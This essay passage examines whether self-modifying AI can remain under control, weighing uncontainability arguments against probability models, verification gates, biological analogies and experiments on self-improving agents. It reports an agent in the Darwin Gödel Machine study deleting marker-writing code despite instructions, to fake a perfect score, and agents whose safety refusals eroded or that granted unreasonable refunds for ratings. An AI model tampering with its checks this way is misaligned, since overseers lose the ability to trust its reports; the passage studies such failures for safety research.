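Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about self-copying space probes, made a more modest case for codes in a discussion that Remmelt Ellen posted. He argued that codes would keep the same programs available for eons, and that these programs could evaluate later changes. He accepted that codes don't cover every change that might come from learning, but thought such changes might preserve an AI's good or bad properties for other reasons.

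Ellen saw a contradiction in a probe that adapts to new surroundings while comparing its new code with the original. This is a contradiction only if the code is compared bit by bit. The original program could instead test what the new code does, though it might not be able to interpret the results. Landry objected that a small stored instruction would be too weak to govern a huge system that had spent ages optimising for something else, like one person trying to direct 100,000 people who are all shouting at one another. The force of this objection depends on the design. The system can easily ignore an instruction that it merely consults, but even a small instruction can be decisive if it controls access to power or hardware.

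### How cells copy DNA

Living cells are a natural test of these arguments, because they have corrected errors for billions of years with machinery that is itself subject to error. A human cell copies more than six billion letters of DNA each time it divides. An enzyme adds the letter that pairs with each letter of the old strand. If the new letter fits badly, the enzyme usually backs up and removes it, a step called proofreading. Other proteins then look for remaining mismatches, cut out the surrounding stretch of the new strand and fill it in again. Typical estimates of the error rates are:

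| After this stage | Errors per letter | Errors per cell division |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the letter | 1 in 100,000 | About 60,000 |
| Proofreading | 1 in 10 million | About 600 |
| Mismatch repair | 1 in a billion or fewer | About 6 or fewer |

Each stage of DNA repair removes roughly 99% of the errors that the previous one left, so every added stage makes an error less likely to survive. Adding steps to Ellen's control process makes a correction less likely to work, because all five steps have to succeed.

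Mismatch repair also depends on a reference, the old strand. When two letters don't match, the repair proteins must replace the one in the new strand, which breaks help to mark in human cells. The repair must happen before the cell copies its DNA again, because copying gives the wrong letter a matching partner and leaves no mismatch to detect. A self-modifying AI could lose its reference in a similar way if it rewrote its tests to agree with a faulty change.

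The genes for the repair proteins are part of the DNA those proteins protect. People with Lynch syndrome inherit one faulty copy of a mismatch repair gene. If a cell then loses the working copy, it collects mutations at a hundred or more times the normal rate. In the most serious forms of the syndrome, roughly half of carriers develop bowel cancer by old age, compared with about 4% of the general population. Here the fault changes the rule the corrector follows, and the theorems about cellular automata don't cover that case.

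### Cancer and faults that escape detection

The body has defences against mutations that DNA repair misses. A cell with badly damaged DNA usually stops dividing or destroys itself, and the immune system kills many abnormal cells. Cancer develops when a line of cells gets past these defences and keeps multiplying. Cells divide about 10¹⁶ times in a human lifetime, and about one person in five develops cancer, so the defences almost always work. Cancer is still a leading cause of death because a single surviving line of cells can kill.

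An experiment on cancer in mice supports Ellen's claim that correction selects for faults that escape detection. In *IFNγ and Lymphocytes Prevent Primary Tumour Development and Shape Tumour Immunogenicity* (2001), Vijay Shankaran and colleagues gave a cancer-causing chemical to normal mice and to mice without working lymphocytes, the immune cells that recognise specific targets. They then transplanted the resulting tumours into healthy mice. All 17 tumours from the normal mice grew, but the recipients rejected 8 of the 20 from the mice without working lymphocytes. The immune systems of the normal mice had apparently already removed the tumours that were easy to recognise.

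But the normal mice also developed far fewer tumours in the first place. A correction method can leave behind the faults that are hardest to detect and still do much more good than harm. Suppose that a program contains 1,000 faults, and that each round of tests finds 90% of the detectable ones but none of the 10 undetectable ones:

| Rounds of testing | Detectable faults | Undetectable faults | Undetectable share |
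|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| 1 | 99 | 10 | 9% |
| 2 | About 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 3 | About 1 | 10 | 91% |

The remaining faults are almost impossible to find with these tests, so a clean fourth round would be little evidence that none remain. But the program now has 11 faults instead of 1,000. Ellen's claim about which faults survive is almost a matter of arithmetic, but the number of survivors grows only if something copies them or creates new ones. If they doubled every round, there would be 80 after three rounds and more than 10,000 after ten.

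A controller can also change its tests. The immune system constantly produces cells with new, partly random receptors, so a variant that escapes one receptor may still be recognized by another. An AI's designers could similarly keep some tests secret or replace them regularly. This doesn't help with harms that none of the tests can measure.

Ellen also claims that adding components makes a system harder to control, but this isn't consistently true of animals. Elephants have many times more cells than people, yet *Potential Mechanisms for Cancer Resistance in Elephants* (Abegglen et al., 2015) estimates that only about 5% of elephants die of cancer. Elephants have about 20 copies of TP53, a gene that helps stop damaged cells from multiplying, while people have one. Larger systems can evidently have better error correction, but elephants acquired theirs through natural selection over millions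 of years, as animals with weaker defences died or left fewer offspring. People couldn't safely improve an AI's defences by letting it fail repeatedly if one failure might be irreversible.

Ellen answers comparisons with living bodies by arguing that evolution preserves the immune system because it helps an animal survive and reproduce. A safety mechanism that people impose on an AI would restrict how the AI's parts spread, so he expects evolution to remove it, as it would remove an immune system that attacked harmless gut bacteria. This concern is reasonable if many variants of an AI compete for hardware and those without the mechanism copy themselves faster. It is much weaker if every copy needs approval from an unchanged checker before it can run, because a variant that disables its own safety mechanism then gains no advantage in copying. This works only as long as no variant finds a way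 to run without approval.

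## How much control is enough over many modifications

In 2006, Yudkowsky set out what a proof that AI can't be made safe would have to show, a criterion that Ellen cites in *The Control Problem*. The proof could show that an AI can't keep its decision system knowably stable, with a low total probability of failure, over many rounds of modifying or copying itself. Or it could show that, as the AI's picture of the world keeps changing, nothing can meet the same standard in tying the decision system to the results its programmers intended. Either way, the proof has to address the total probability of failure, so showing that some effects escape control isn't enough.

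Ellen asks whether the control possible exceeds the control necessary. Control is sufficient for a given period if the total probability of an unacceptable failure stays below whatever limit people set. Ellen claims that nobody can guarantee that it will (uncontainability). Ellen also makes the much stronger claim that the probability of human extinction approaches 1 over the long term, in practice decades to centuries (convergence).

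### Adding up small risks

Let pₙ be the failure probability of the nth modification, the chance that it causes an uncorrected, unacceptable failure, given that none has happened before. The chance of surviving the first n modifications is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If each modification has a 0.001 probability of failure, the chance of surviving 10,000 modifications is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00005. If the probability starts at 0.001 and halves with each modification, the probabilities add up to 0.002, so the chance of surviving forever exceeds 0.998.

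If each modification's probability of failure is below 1, long-run survival has a positive probability if and only if these probabilities have a finite sum. Since 1 − p is never more than e⁻ᵖ, the chance of survival is at most e raised to minus the sum, which goes to zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the probabilities after some point add up to less than 1. The chance of a failure after that point is at most their sum, so survival has a positive probability both up to that point and from then on.

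| Failure probability of the nth modification | Sum | Chance of surviving 10,000 | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 every time | Infinite | 0.00005 | 0 |
| 0.001 ÷ n | Infinite | 0.990 | 0 |
| 0.001 ÷ n² | 0.0016 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 0.001, then halving | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 0.5, then halving | 1 | 0.289 | 0.289 |

The system in the last row will probably fail, even though its failure probabilities have a finite sum. The system with a failure probability of 0.001 ÷ n is certain to fail eventually, yet it has a 98.6% chance of surviving a million modifications and a 79% chance of surviving 10¹⁰⁰. Over any real period, the risk depends on the sum of the failure probabilities for the modifications made in that period. To keep the risk over 10,000 modifications below 1%, the average failure probability has to be about one in a million.

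Over a billion modifications, an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure at each one adds up to near certainty, but a one-in-a-trillion chance adds up to only about 0.1%. Yudkowsky was therefore wrong to argue that any independent chance of failure would add up to near certainty. He wanted designs that avoid an independent risk with each change, for example by proving every change safe from the same axioms. The failures would then be linked, because all the proofs would depend on whether those axioms are adequate.

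Links of this kind make a large difference. Suppose a checker has a 50% chance of being sound and a 50% chance of having a flaw that lets through a fatal change 0.2% of the time. The first modification has a failure probability of 0.001, as in the first row of the table, but the chance of surviving 10,000 modifications is about 50%. After 1,000 safe modifications, the chance that the checker is flawed has dropped to 12%, and the next modification has a failure probability of 0.00024. These probabilities fall because the safe record is evidence that the checker was sound from the start, not because the checker has improved.

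### Why the probability might fall or stop falling

Learning can reduce the chance that a change fails, because each fault the controller finds can become a permanent test. Making fewer changes also reduces the total risk. An AI that modified itself every hour for a century would make about 877,000 changes, so keeping the total risk to 1% would require an average failure probability of about one in 88 million per change. With one change a month, the average could be one in 120,000. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026) argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to, because the improved version would threaten the original much as a smarter-than-human AI threatens people. Even if this is right, the argument applies more clearly to deliberate upgrades than to the small changes an AI makes whenever it learns.

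Designers can also widen the safety margin as the number of changes grows. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) bounds the total error over a finite number of checks by repeating each one and taking a majority vote. With N repeats, the vote is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18) if each run is right at least two-thirds of the time, independently of the others. Keeping the total error below 1% takes 249 repeats per check for 10,000 checks and 332 for a million, so a hundred times as many checks need only a third more repeats each. Repetition doesn't help if the check gets a particular change wrong every time.

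Another proposal, from a critic of Ellen's, is to divide power among several AI agents that restrain any one that goes wrong. If each of five agents independently had a 1% chance of going wrong in a year, and the others always repaired any failure by the next year, a majority would go wrong in the same year about once in 100,000 years. Ellen replied that agents running on one network have no stable boundaries, so one might hijack another and their failures would no longer be independent.

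New kinds of fault could stop the failure probability from falling, since tests based on old faults may not detect them. Competition could have the same effect if developers, or the AI systems themselves, gained an advantage by skipping checks. Wear sets a minimum failure probability, because a finite machine always has some chance of losing all its backups at once. Over infinite time, even a minuscule constant chance makes failure certain, so wear rules out perpetual safety. But this doesn't mean a machine will fail within centuries. If the chance is 10⁻⁶⁰ a day, as for the ten copies of a rule in the earlier example, the expected wait is more than 10⁵⁷ years.

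The probability that a modification causes failure depends on how many dangerous faults it creates and how many of them the controller misses. Suppose each modification creates twice as many dangerous faults as the last. If the chance of missing each fault drops by three-quarters every time, the failure probability halves with each modification, and the AI may never fail. If the chance of missing a fault only halves, the failure probability stays constant, and the AI will eventually fail. Growing complexity therefore doesn't by itself make eventual failure certain.

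### The dispute over Petillo's fifth premise

Petillo's fifth premise is that preserving an AI's values takes more control than any system could have. Mitchell Porter objected to the same claim in Ellen's version of the argument. He took Ellen to be saying that evolutionary feedback must overwhelm every self-maintaining control system, and that no self-modifying learner can guarantee anything about its future decisions. Porter thought that some minds in some worlds would succeed and others wouldn't. He was confident that people could construct toy worlds in which both statements were false, and he asked what feature of the real world would prevent every possible mind from succeeding.

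The program that keeps changing its answers but only ever gives even numbers from 0 to 100 is a toy counterexample to the second statement. A counterexample to the first is a group of robots that build every new robot from a master plan that none of them can alter. Differences between robots are never inherited, so selection cannot change later generations. Neither example resembles a general AI that learns from an open environment, but Porter needed only one counterexample to a claim about all systems.

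Ellen replied that control and evolution both work through feedback, but a controller can act only on effects that it senses and processes, while selection can act on any physical effect that helps a component persist or spread. He also holds that a system can control a smaller share of its own effects as its components multiply. He wants critics to show that the forces of selection are simple enough for the AI to model. One reader found the claim that selection would overcome control "more asserted than proven".

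The asymmetry in the reply is real, but having more channels doesn't make selection stronger. Most physical effects of a circuit don't affect how often anyone copies it. Selection on the few that do can be slow or fast, and a controller can counter it by restricting what may be copied, without modelling the selection.

Porter's other example was the Hindu majority in India, who have refused to eat cows for many generations even though the meat would obviously be useful. He suggested that an AI with superhuman robustness might fail so rarely that nobody would expect a failure even on geological timescales. Ellen answered that examples from human society leave out what is distinctive about self-sufficient machinery. A commenter on *Designing for Perpetual Control* made a point similar to Porter's, that humanity is also a perpetual learning system and the same logic should apply to its control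 of itself. People share bodily needs that machines lack, and Ellen considers this difference essential, but the comparison still counts against any argument that relies on learning alone.

Critics of Petillo's post disputed the fifth premise on engineering grounds. One accepted that small errors are nearly inevitable but denied that they have to compound. He argued that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and that an AI could operate well below the limits of its ability and use the spare resources for backups. Since building such protections takes intelligence, he expected a more intelligent AI to find control easier. Another critic thought Petillo was describing an incompetent superintelligence that had put too little effort into monitoring its side effects.

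Petillo answered that more effort wouldn't help if the task was impossible, and denied that the argument needs infinite time. He said the problem differs from ordinary engineering in two ways. First, the AI would shape world events, so it would have far more to control. Second, people have a reason to notice and change course when a technology they use threatens them, but an AI wouldn't depend on the living world and could destroy the conditions for human life without harming itself.

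Ellen added that backups work well in aircraft because the code isn't constantly changing. Another defender of the argument wrote that learning made systems more tractable in earlier engineering, but an AI is itself learning, so the number of relevant unknowns can never be assumed to fall. This claim matters most for the sum of the failure probabilities, because if he is right, the failure probability may not fall either. But an AI's learning also adds to what its controller knows, and he gives no measurement of the failure probability. The critics have no measurement showing that it falls. The possibility that it falls is enough for them to refute a claim of impossibility, but they would need evidence to show that a particular AI was safe.

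### Formal models of repeated self-modification

Several researchers have since expressed parts of this comparison mathematically. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical tests. The AI compares each proposed version with its current one on fresh data and switches only if the evidence is strong enough. The designers set a total error budget, such as 5%, and give the kth attempt 5% ÷ k(k + 1). The first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%, and the shares add up to 5% over an endless series of attempts.

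Wu and colleagues prove that the chance of ever adopting a version that isn't an improvement is then at most 5%, however many attempts the AI makes. They state that a nonzero error rate at each attempt doesn't imply eventual failure. The number of comparisons needed also grows slowly as the tests get stricter. By the paper's formula, a 90% chance of recognising a gain of 10 percentage points takes about 2,400 comparisons on the first attempt and about 7,600 on the ten-thousandth. The size of the gain matters more, since a gain of 1 point takes a hundred times as many comparisons.

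Requiring a strict improvement also prevents a slow decline. If a test lets each new version be up to 1% worse than the last, 100 approved changes can leave the system with 37% of its original performance. Wu and colleagues credit earlier work on medical software with identifying this problem.

The guarantee assumes that the objective stays the same, that the test data remain valid, and that the AI can't alter the evaluator or the record of the budget. It also applies only to average scores, so a change could raise the average and still introduce a rare catastrophe. Wu and colleagues say their result doesn't bound such losses. Their model shows that repeated risks need not add up to certain failure, but it doesn't show that anyone can test for safety in this way.

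*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) comes closest to comparing the control that is possible with the control that is needed. It sets two conditions for a gate that approves or rejects each change in an endless series. The probabilities of accepting an unsafe change must have a finite sum, and the probabilities of accepting a safe one must have an infinite sum so that the AI never stops improving.

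Scrivens proves that a gate which classifies changes by their features can't meet both conditions if safe and unsafe changes overlap and the permitted risk falls at least as fast as 1 ÷ nᵖ for some p above 1. A stricter threshold rejects nearly all the safe changes along with the unsafe ones. In his example, each change gets a score, and the average scores of safe and unsafe changes are one standard deviation apart. A gate that accepts one in a million unsafe changes would approve about 87 of a million safe ones. A gate that could prove half of the safe changes safe would approve 500,000.

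The number of safe changes the classifier can approve depends heavily on how far apart the average scores are. If they were five standard deviations apart, the same formula would let the classifier approve about 60% of safe changes at the same risk. Scrivens reports separations below 0.1 in the three systems he measured, which supports his pessimism about classifiers for those systems. His theorem assumes that the two distributions stay fixed, or at least never become too easy to tell apart, and that the AI's parameters vary continuously. He also notes that the impossibility does not hold for some risk schedules that fall more slowly, though the number of approved changes then grows very slowly.

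His first condition is stricter than survival requires. It limits the chance that the gate accepts a change *given that the change is unsafe*, but the probability of failure is this chance multiplied by the share of proposals that are unsafe. If the AI learned to halve that share with each proposal, a gate that always let through 1% of unsafe changes would still have a finite total risk.

Scrivens also shows that a gate relying on proof avoids the impossibility. If an AI's behaviour moves by at most L units for each unit of change in its weights, and it is m units from the nearest unsafe behaviour, then any change smaller than m ÷ L is safe. He tried this on GPT-2, a small language model, by adjusting 147,456 added weights. The gate accepted 35.2% of safe changes and no unsafe ones, provided his estimates of L were correct. But like other proofs of safety, the method needs a precise definition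 of unsafe behaviour.

Both models allow changes to be refused. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of the evidence for each test has a fixed limit, the expected number of accepted changes is finite. An AI with a fixed capacity for testing may therefore have to stop improving to stay safe. It would lose the benefits of further improvements, but this would not be catastrophic unless it needed more changes to cope with new dangers.

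Ellen and Landry have planned their own model with the researcher Anders Sandberg. The project description, *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, acknowledges that nobody had yet proved uncontainability from sound premises in mathematical notation. It says Landry had formalised his reasoning, but in a form other researchers couldn't readily check. Sandberg's toy model represents the AI as a function with yes-or-no outputs and varies the function's complexity and "hashiness" (how thoroughly it mixes information). In a very hashy function, changing one input can change the output unpredictably, so a simpler controller may be unable to tell which actions lead to disaster.

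The group planned to draft a paper but doesn't appear to have published the theorem. Even with the theorem, someone would still have to show that the real consequences of an AI's actions are hashy enough, and that the controller can't avoid the unpredictable actions or override their outputs.

### Four meanings of "uncontrollable"

Calling an AI uncontrollable could mean that control is logically impossible, physically impossible, impossible to guarantee, or will probably fail. Chin and colleagues add that control comes in degrees and depends on who is meant to have it and at what level, so a company could lose control of one product while people kept control of their food supply.

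The arguments don't establish logical impossibility, because there is no contradiction in a system that changes forever while its failure probabilities have a finite sum. The conclusion does follow if we add Petillo's fifth premise, but that premise is a claim about the world and would need proof.

Ellen and Yampolskiy both compare safe AI to a perpetual motion machine to argue that it is physically impossible. *Why They Disagree* reconstructs Yampolskiy's version, in which permanent safety amounts to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion, but no known law sets a minimum failure probability for AI high enough to matter within centuries. Having no bugs is also a far stricter requirement than survival, since most bugs don't kill anyone.

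The claim that safety can't be guaranteed has much better support. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem rules out a general algorithm that could provide a guarantee for every self-modifying program, and a record without failures doesn't provide one either. If the failure probability were a constant 0.0003 per modification, an AI would still have a 5% chance of getting through 10,000 modifications safely, and then a 95% chance of failing during the next 10,000. Ruling out a constant failure probability of one in a million, with 95% confidence, would take about three million modifications without a failure, and the result would apply to later modifications only if they carried the same risk. Ellen's uncontainability is a stronger claim because it means no method could ever supply a guarantee, and the limits on general algorithms and testing don't prove that for every possible design.

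Whether the risk is high depends on how large the failure probabilities are and how they change. The arguments give reasons for concern but don't include estimates of either. Ellen thinks uncontainability alone would be enough reason never to build general AI, because people couldn't recover from extinction. Porter thinks calling the problem logically unsolvable weakens the case for a ban. If he were arguing for one, he would say that building such an AI was unwise.

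## Experiments with systems that alter themselves

Experiments offer some evidence on whether failures become more or less likely as a system modifies itself. Ashby's homeostat, completed in 1948, was one of the earliest machines built to modify itself. More recent experiments use AI agents that rewrite their own code, instructions, memory or weights, and some test whether an agent that refused harmful requests still refuses them after the changes.

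### The homeostat

The homeostat has four connected units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. A unit sends out more current the further its magnet swings from the centre, and this current pushes the magnets of the other three units one way or the other (Ashby, 1952, *Design for a Brain*). With some connections, the magnets settle at the centre and return there if displaced, but with others they drive one another outwards faster and faster.

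Each unit also has a rotary switch with 25 positions, which change how the incoming currents act on its magnet. Ashby took the values for these positions from a table of random numbers. If a magnet swings about 45° from the centre, a relay moves the switch to its next position and keeps moving it until the magnet comes back. The four switches have 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Ashby called a system like this ultrastable. Ordinary feedback holds the magnets steady, and if it fails, a second mechanism changes the feedback until they are stable again.

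Ashby compared the homeostat with an aircraft's autopilot. If a mechanic connects an ordinary autopilot to the wing flaps backwards, it will make a small roll worse until the plane crashes. An ultrastable autopilot would also worsen the roll at first, but the growing roll would trigger new settings until one levelled the plane.

In one test with a single unit, Ashby reversed a connection so that the feedback pushed the magnet outwards. The first new switch position restored stability. When he reversed the connection again, three positions failed and the fourth worked. He also joined two of the magnets with a glass fibre, a complication he hadn't thought of when he built the machine. The homeostat contained no description of the fibre, but it found a setting that was stable with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable.

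The homeostat therefore shows that a system can regulate itself while changing its own regulator. However, it could change only its connections. The 45° limit, which served as its reference, and the relays that enforced it stayed fixed. The machine also detected a bad setting only when a magnet reached the limit. Ashby pointed out that a living creature must begin to change its behaviour before conditions become fatal. The backwards autopilot likewise needs enough height to try several settings.

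### Why parts need some independence

Ashby didn't think a larger homeostat could explain how a brain adapts, because the search would take too long. If each setting has a one-in-ten chance of being stable in a given environment, and the machine takes a second on average to find a stable one, then finding a single setting that works in three environments takes an average of 100 seconds. Finding one that works in 20 takes 10¹⁹ seconds, or about 320 billion years.

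Adding parts has the same effect if they all have to be right at once. Ashby imagined a system of 1,000 variables, each with a 50% chance per second of becoming stable:

| How the variables become stable | Average time for all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| All at the same moment | 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| One after another | About 33 minutes |
| Independently, at the same time | About 11 seconds |

Ashby's figures for the last two rows, 8 minutes and half a second, are too short, but the contrast is just as large. In those rows, each variable stays stable once it stabilizes, while the others continue searching. In the fully connected homeostat, a new setting for one unit can upset all the others. The machine also loses its adaptation to one environment when it adapts to another.

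These calculations support part of Ellen's argument. If every change to an AI disturbed everything else it did, trial and error would be a hopeless way to find a safe arrangement. The calculations also show that the number of parts matters much less than how strongly they affect one another. Ashby thought that adaptation requires both connection and independence between parts. A learner driver may swerve towards the pavement when changing gear, while an experienced driver can change gear without affecting the steering, even though the same person controls both.

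### An agent that rewrites its own code

The homeostat's search was blind, but an AI agent can study its failures before it decides what to change. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a coding agent built around the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Their program then repeated four steps 80 times:

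1. It chose a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that had high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent read the records of its own test runs and proposed an improvement.
3. The parent wrote the improvement into its own code, which produced a new agent.
4. The program tested the new agent on coding tasks and archived it if it ran and could still edit code.

The agents could change their tools, their instructions and the order in which they worked, but not the language model's weights, the tests, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. They ran in isolated environments with time limits.

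The best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, while the original solved 20%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had developed more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. Picking the highest scorer from many agents probably exaggerates the gain a little, but luck can't explain most of the gain. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never encountered.

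Progress soon slowed when Zhang and colleagues always used the original agent to make the changes. It also suffered when they kept only the latest agent, because one bad change made later improvements harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements, like the one in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, would have rejected both. Designers can avoid rejecting such useful steps by letting an AI explore bad versions in isolation and applying the strict rule only when choosing a version to use.

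Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents. But even if a perfect inspection of 80 new agents had found none, the chance of a modification causing such behaviour could still have been as high as 3.7% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The benchmarks measured only coding, so they would not have revealed most other harms.

Unwanted behaviour did appear in a side experiment. The language model's output sometimes described tool calls that had never happened and included made-up results. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this. To measure progress, they put markers in the record of every real tool call, so a marker in the model's own text meant that the call was fake. One agent achieved a perfect score after only two modifications. Despite instructions not to change the markers, it had deleted the code that wrote them, which left nothing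 to detect.

The agent altered the measurement instead of improving the behavior being measured. It was able to edit the sensor's code, and did so despite an instruction to leave it alone. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the code that checked for markers, and they report that agents gamed the score more often when it was visible. They could trace this case because the archive recorded every change. Another agent in the same experiment scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating, partly by removing invented tool calls from the model's text.

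### Fewer fixed parts

Later systems can change more of this process. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. It also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified.

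Such changes make earlier safety tests less informative. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that if the mechanism that selects an AI's successors changes, people must recheck any guarantee they established for the old one. A new mechanism might relax the standard for accepting changes or try modifications the old one excluded. In the homeostat, this would be like letting the switches move the 45° limit.

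### Safety before and after self-modification

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether self-modification unintentionally makes agents less safe. They looked for this effect, which they call misevolution, in changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

In the memory experiment, a coding agent worked on ordinary programming problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. Shao and colleagues then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those notes. In the workflow experiment, a program spent 20 iterations looking for the sequence of steps that solved the most coding problems. As simple remedies, Shao and colleagues told the first agent to treat its notes as references instead of rules, and the second to pay attention to safety when it combined answers.

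| Response to requests for harmful code | Before | After self-modification | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful request succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful request succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The remedies reversed roughly a fifth to two-fifths of the damage. The new workflow, which looked harmless, produced three answers and selected the best. That tended to mean the most detailed, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request was often the most dangerous. The cause of the memory result is less clear. The experiment compared an agent with notes to one without, so either the strategies themselves or the mere presence of a long block of programming advice could have weakened the refusals.

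Changes to the weights had a more gradual effect. Shao and colleagues trained two models for 200 steps on coding problems the models had set themselves, and tested their safety every ten steps. Safety tended to decline throughout, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one such model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its original level.

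In another experiment, an agent's behaviour changed abruptly during 100 simulated rounds of customer service. It remained safe for the first 50 rounds, then gave a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating. By round 60, it had learned to associate refunds with high ratings, and its safety collapsed. Each check used only ten test questions, so the rates are uncertain, but the conversation records support this explanation. A controller that predicted the agent's behaviour from its slow drift up to round 50 would have had no warning of the collapse.

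The tool experiments had no earlier measurements for comparison. In 25 pairs of tasks, agents first built a tool for a harmless job and then could reuse it where security mattered. Across eight language models, they acted unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. Agents also had to decide whether to adopt public software in which Shao and colleagues had hidden malicious code. The most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the time, but when told to assess the software's safety first, it refused 69% of the time. The model already had much of the ability to detect the danger but didn't use it unprompted, which illustrates the difference between intrinsic and effective variety.

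*SEABench* (2026) criticises the misevolution study for comparing average safety before and after evolution without showing that self-modification, rather than chance or another cause, produced particular failures. Its benchmark is designed to trace failures to specific changes in an agent's files, memory or tools over longer periods. The criticism has less force for one of the memory tests, in which seven language models all behaved safely without memories but often misled or harmed customers and patients when given them. However, Shao and colleagues wrote those memories by hand, so the test shows that bad experience can cause such behaviour but doesn't measure how often agents acquire such experience.

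Misevolution is good evidence that safety doesn't persist on its own. It is weaker evidence that an internal controller can't preserve safety, because the original systems had no controller for it. They kept changes that improved their programming performance or customer ratings, and nothing in the process rejected changes that made them less likely to refuse harmful requests. The remedies were mostly a sentence or two of extra instructions. Shao and colleagues also suggest scanning each new tool for weaknesses and checking it again before reuse, but did not test this. *SAHOO* (2026) goes further and proposes monitoring quality and alignment together during self-improvement, using several measures of drift.

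### Automated researchers that repair other models

Deliberate correction has had much better results. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that retrains language models to reduce particular failures with little human help. The agent reduced political bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with one kind of disguised harmful request.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a larger test in which its model Claude acted as an automated researcher and tried to repair ten alignment failures in other models. For all ten, Claude found training methods that improved the relevant safety scores without reducing the models' general abilities. The best methods also worked on safety tests that Anthropic had withheld from Claude, and on Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. They worked on models more than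 four times as large as those Claude had practised on.

For deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. If the model had started at 60%, the automated researchers would have raised its score to 94% and the human researchers to 68%. The two groups may not have had the same number of attempts. Anthropic describes the human contribution as ideas from experienced researchers, whereas the automated researchers reached their result through repeated testing. The ability to run many tests easily is an advantage of automation, but the result doesn't show that the automated researchers had better judgement.

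A method that had merely learned to pass the original tests would probably have failed the withheld ones, so the withheld tests make it less likely that Claude had done the equivalent of deleting the markers. However, people chose the ten failures and supplied ways to measure them, so the study doesn't show that an automated researcher would notice a harm nobody had defined. The models being repaired were also smaller than those such a method would eventually have to correct.

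Claude was working on other models rather than itself, so the control came from a separate system. An AI could use the same methods as part of an internal controller, but its changes to itself might then affect the researcher it depended on. The study tested whether a repair worked, but not whether it would last while the repaired model kept modifying itself.

### How safety changes over many modifications

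*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed one agent for more than 800 steps while it performed harmless tasks on websites and stored its experience. The success rate of attacks on the agent rose from about 52% to over 55% and never returned to its starting level. The paper concludes that this decline in safety wasn't due to chance. But a rise of about three percentage points in one experiment is small. Repeating the experiment would be a stronger test than following the same agent for longer.

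The rise was also much slower than some warnings suggest. To illustrate compounding, *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) assumes that safety falls by 1% with each generation and calculates that it would be 40% lower after 50 generations. At that rate, almost nothing would be left after 800. In the website experiment, the measured share of attacks that failed fell from about 48% to 45%, an average loss of less than 0.01% per step. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because one new entry in a memory is a smaller change than a new generation of agent.

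An agent may also be a poor judge of its own changes. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) let language models revise themselves repeatedly and found that the words they used to describe their core values remained stable. In a run of 101 iterations by GPT-4o, a blinded judge compared 20 accepted changes with the versions before them and couldn't tell them apart. With GPT-5.1, the judge rated accepted changes as worse than the previous versions more often than better. The models had accepted each change after a single test conversation, without considering that another might have gone differently. Reliably recognising even a 10-point improvement takes thousands of comparisons, according to the formula in *Statistical Gödel Machines*.

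The paper warns that a model's behaviour can change while the wording of its values stays the same, as with the shop agent, whose rule about personal data remained intact. It adds that only tests of behaviour could show whether the model's alignment had survived.

Keeping old versions can help with recovery. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) found that failures persisted across generations of agents, and that repairs generally worked better when they started from the initial program instead of the failed one, though the size of the advantage depended on which model did the editing. New tests could expose a fault, but the faulty program sometimes still ranked above a correct repair already in the archive because of the agents' old scores. A backup is therefore of limited use if versions are chosen using scores from before the fault was known. The study also notes that a correct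 final program doesn't show that earlier versions ran safely.

All of these experiments cover a limited number of changes and look for errors defined in advance. They can detect drift and show that a particular safeguard keeps a particular measure steady for a hundred or a thousand steps. To extend that result to a million steps, researchers would have to assume that later changes resemble the ones they tested. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists as unsolved the problem of evaluating safety when the system and its evaluator change together. Experimenters can keep the evaluator fixed so that its scores remain comparable across versions, but it may then miss kinds of harm that became possible only after they designed it.

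## What the record of AI laboratories shows about detecting and correcting faults

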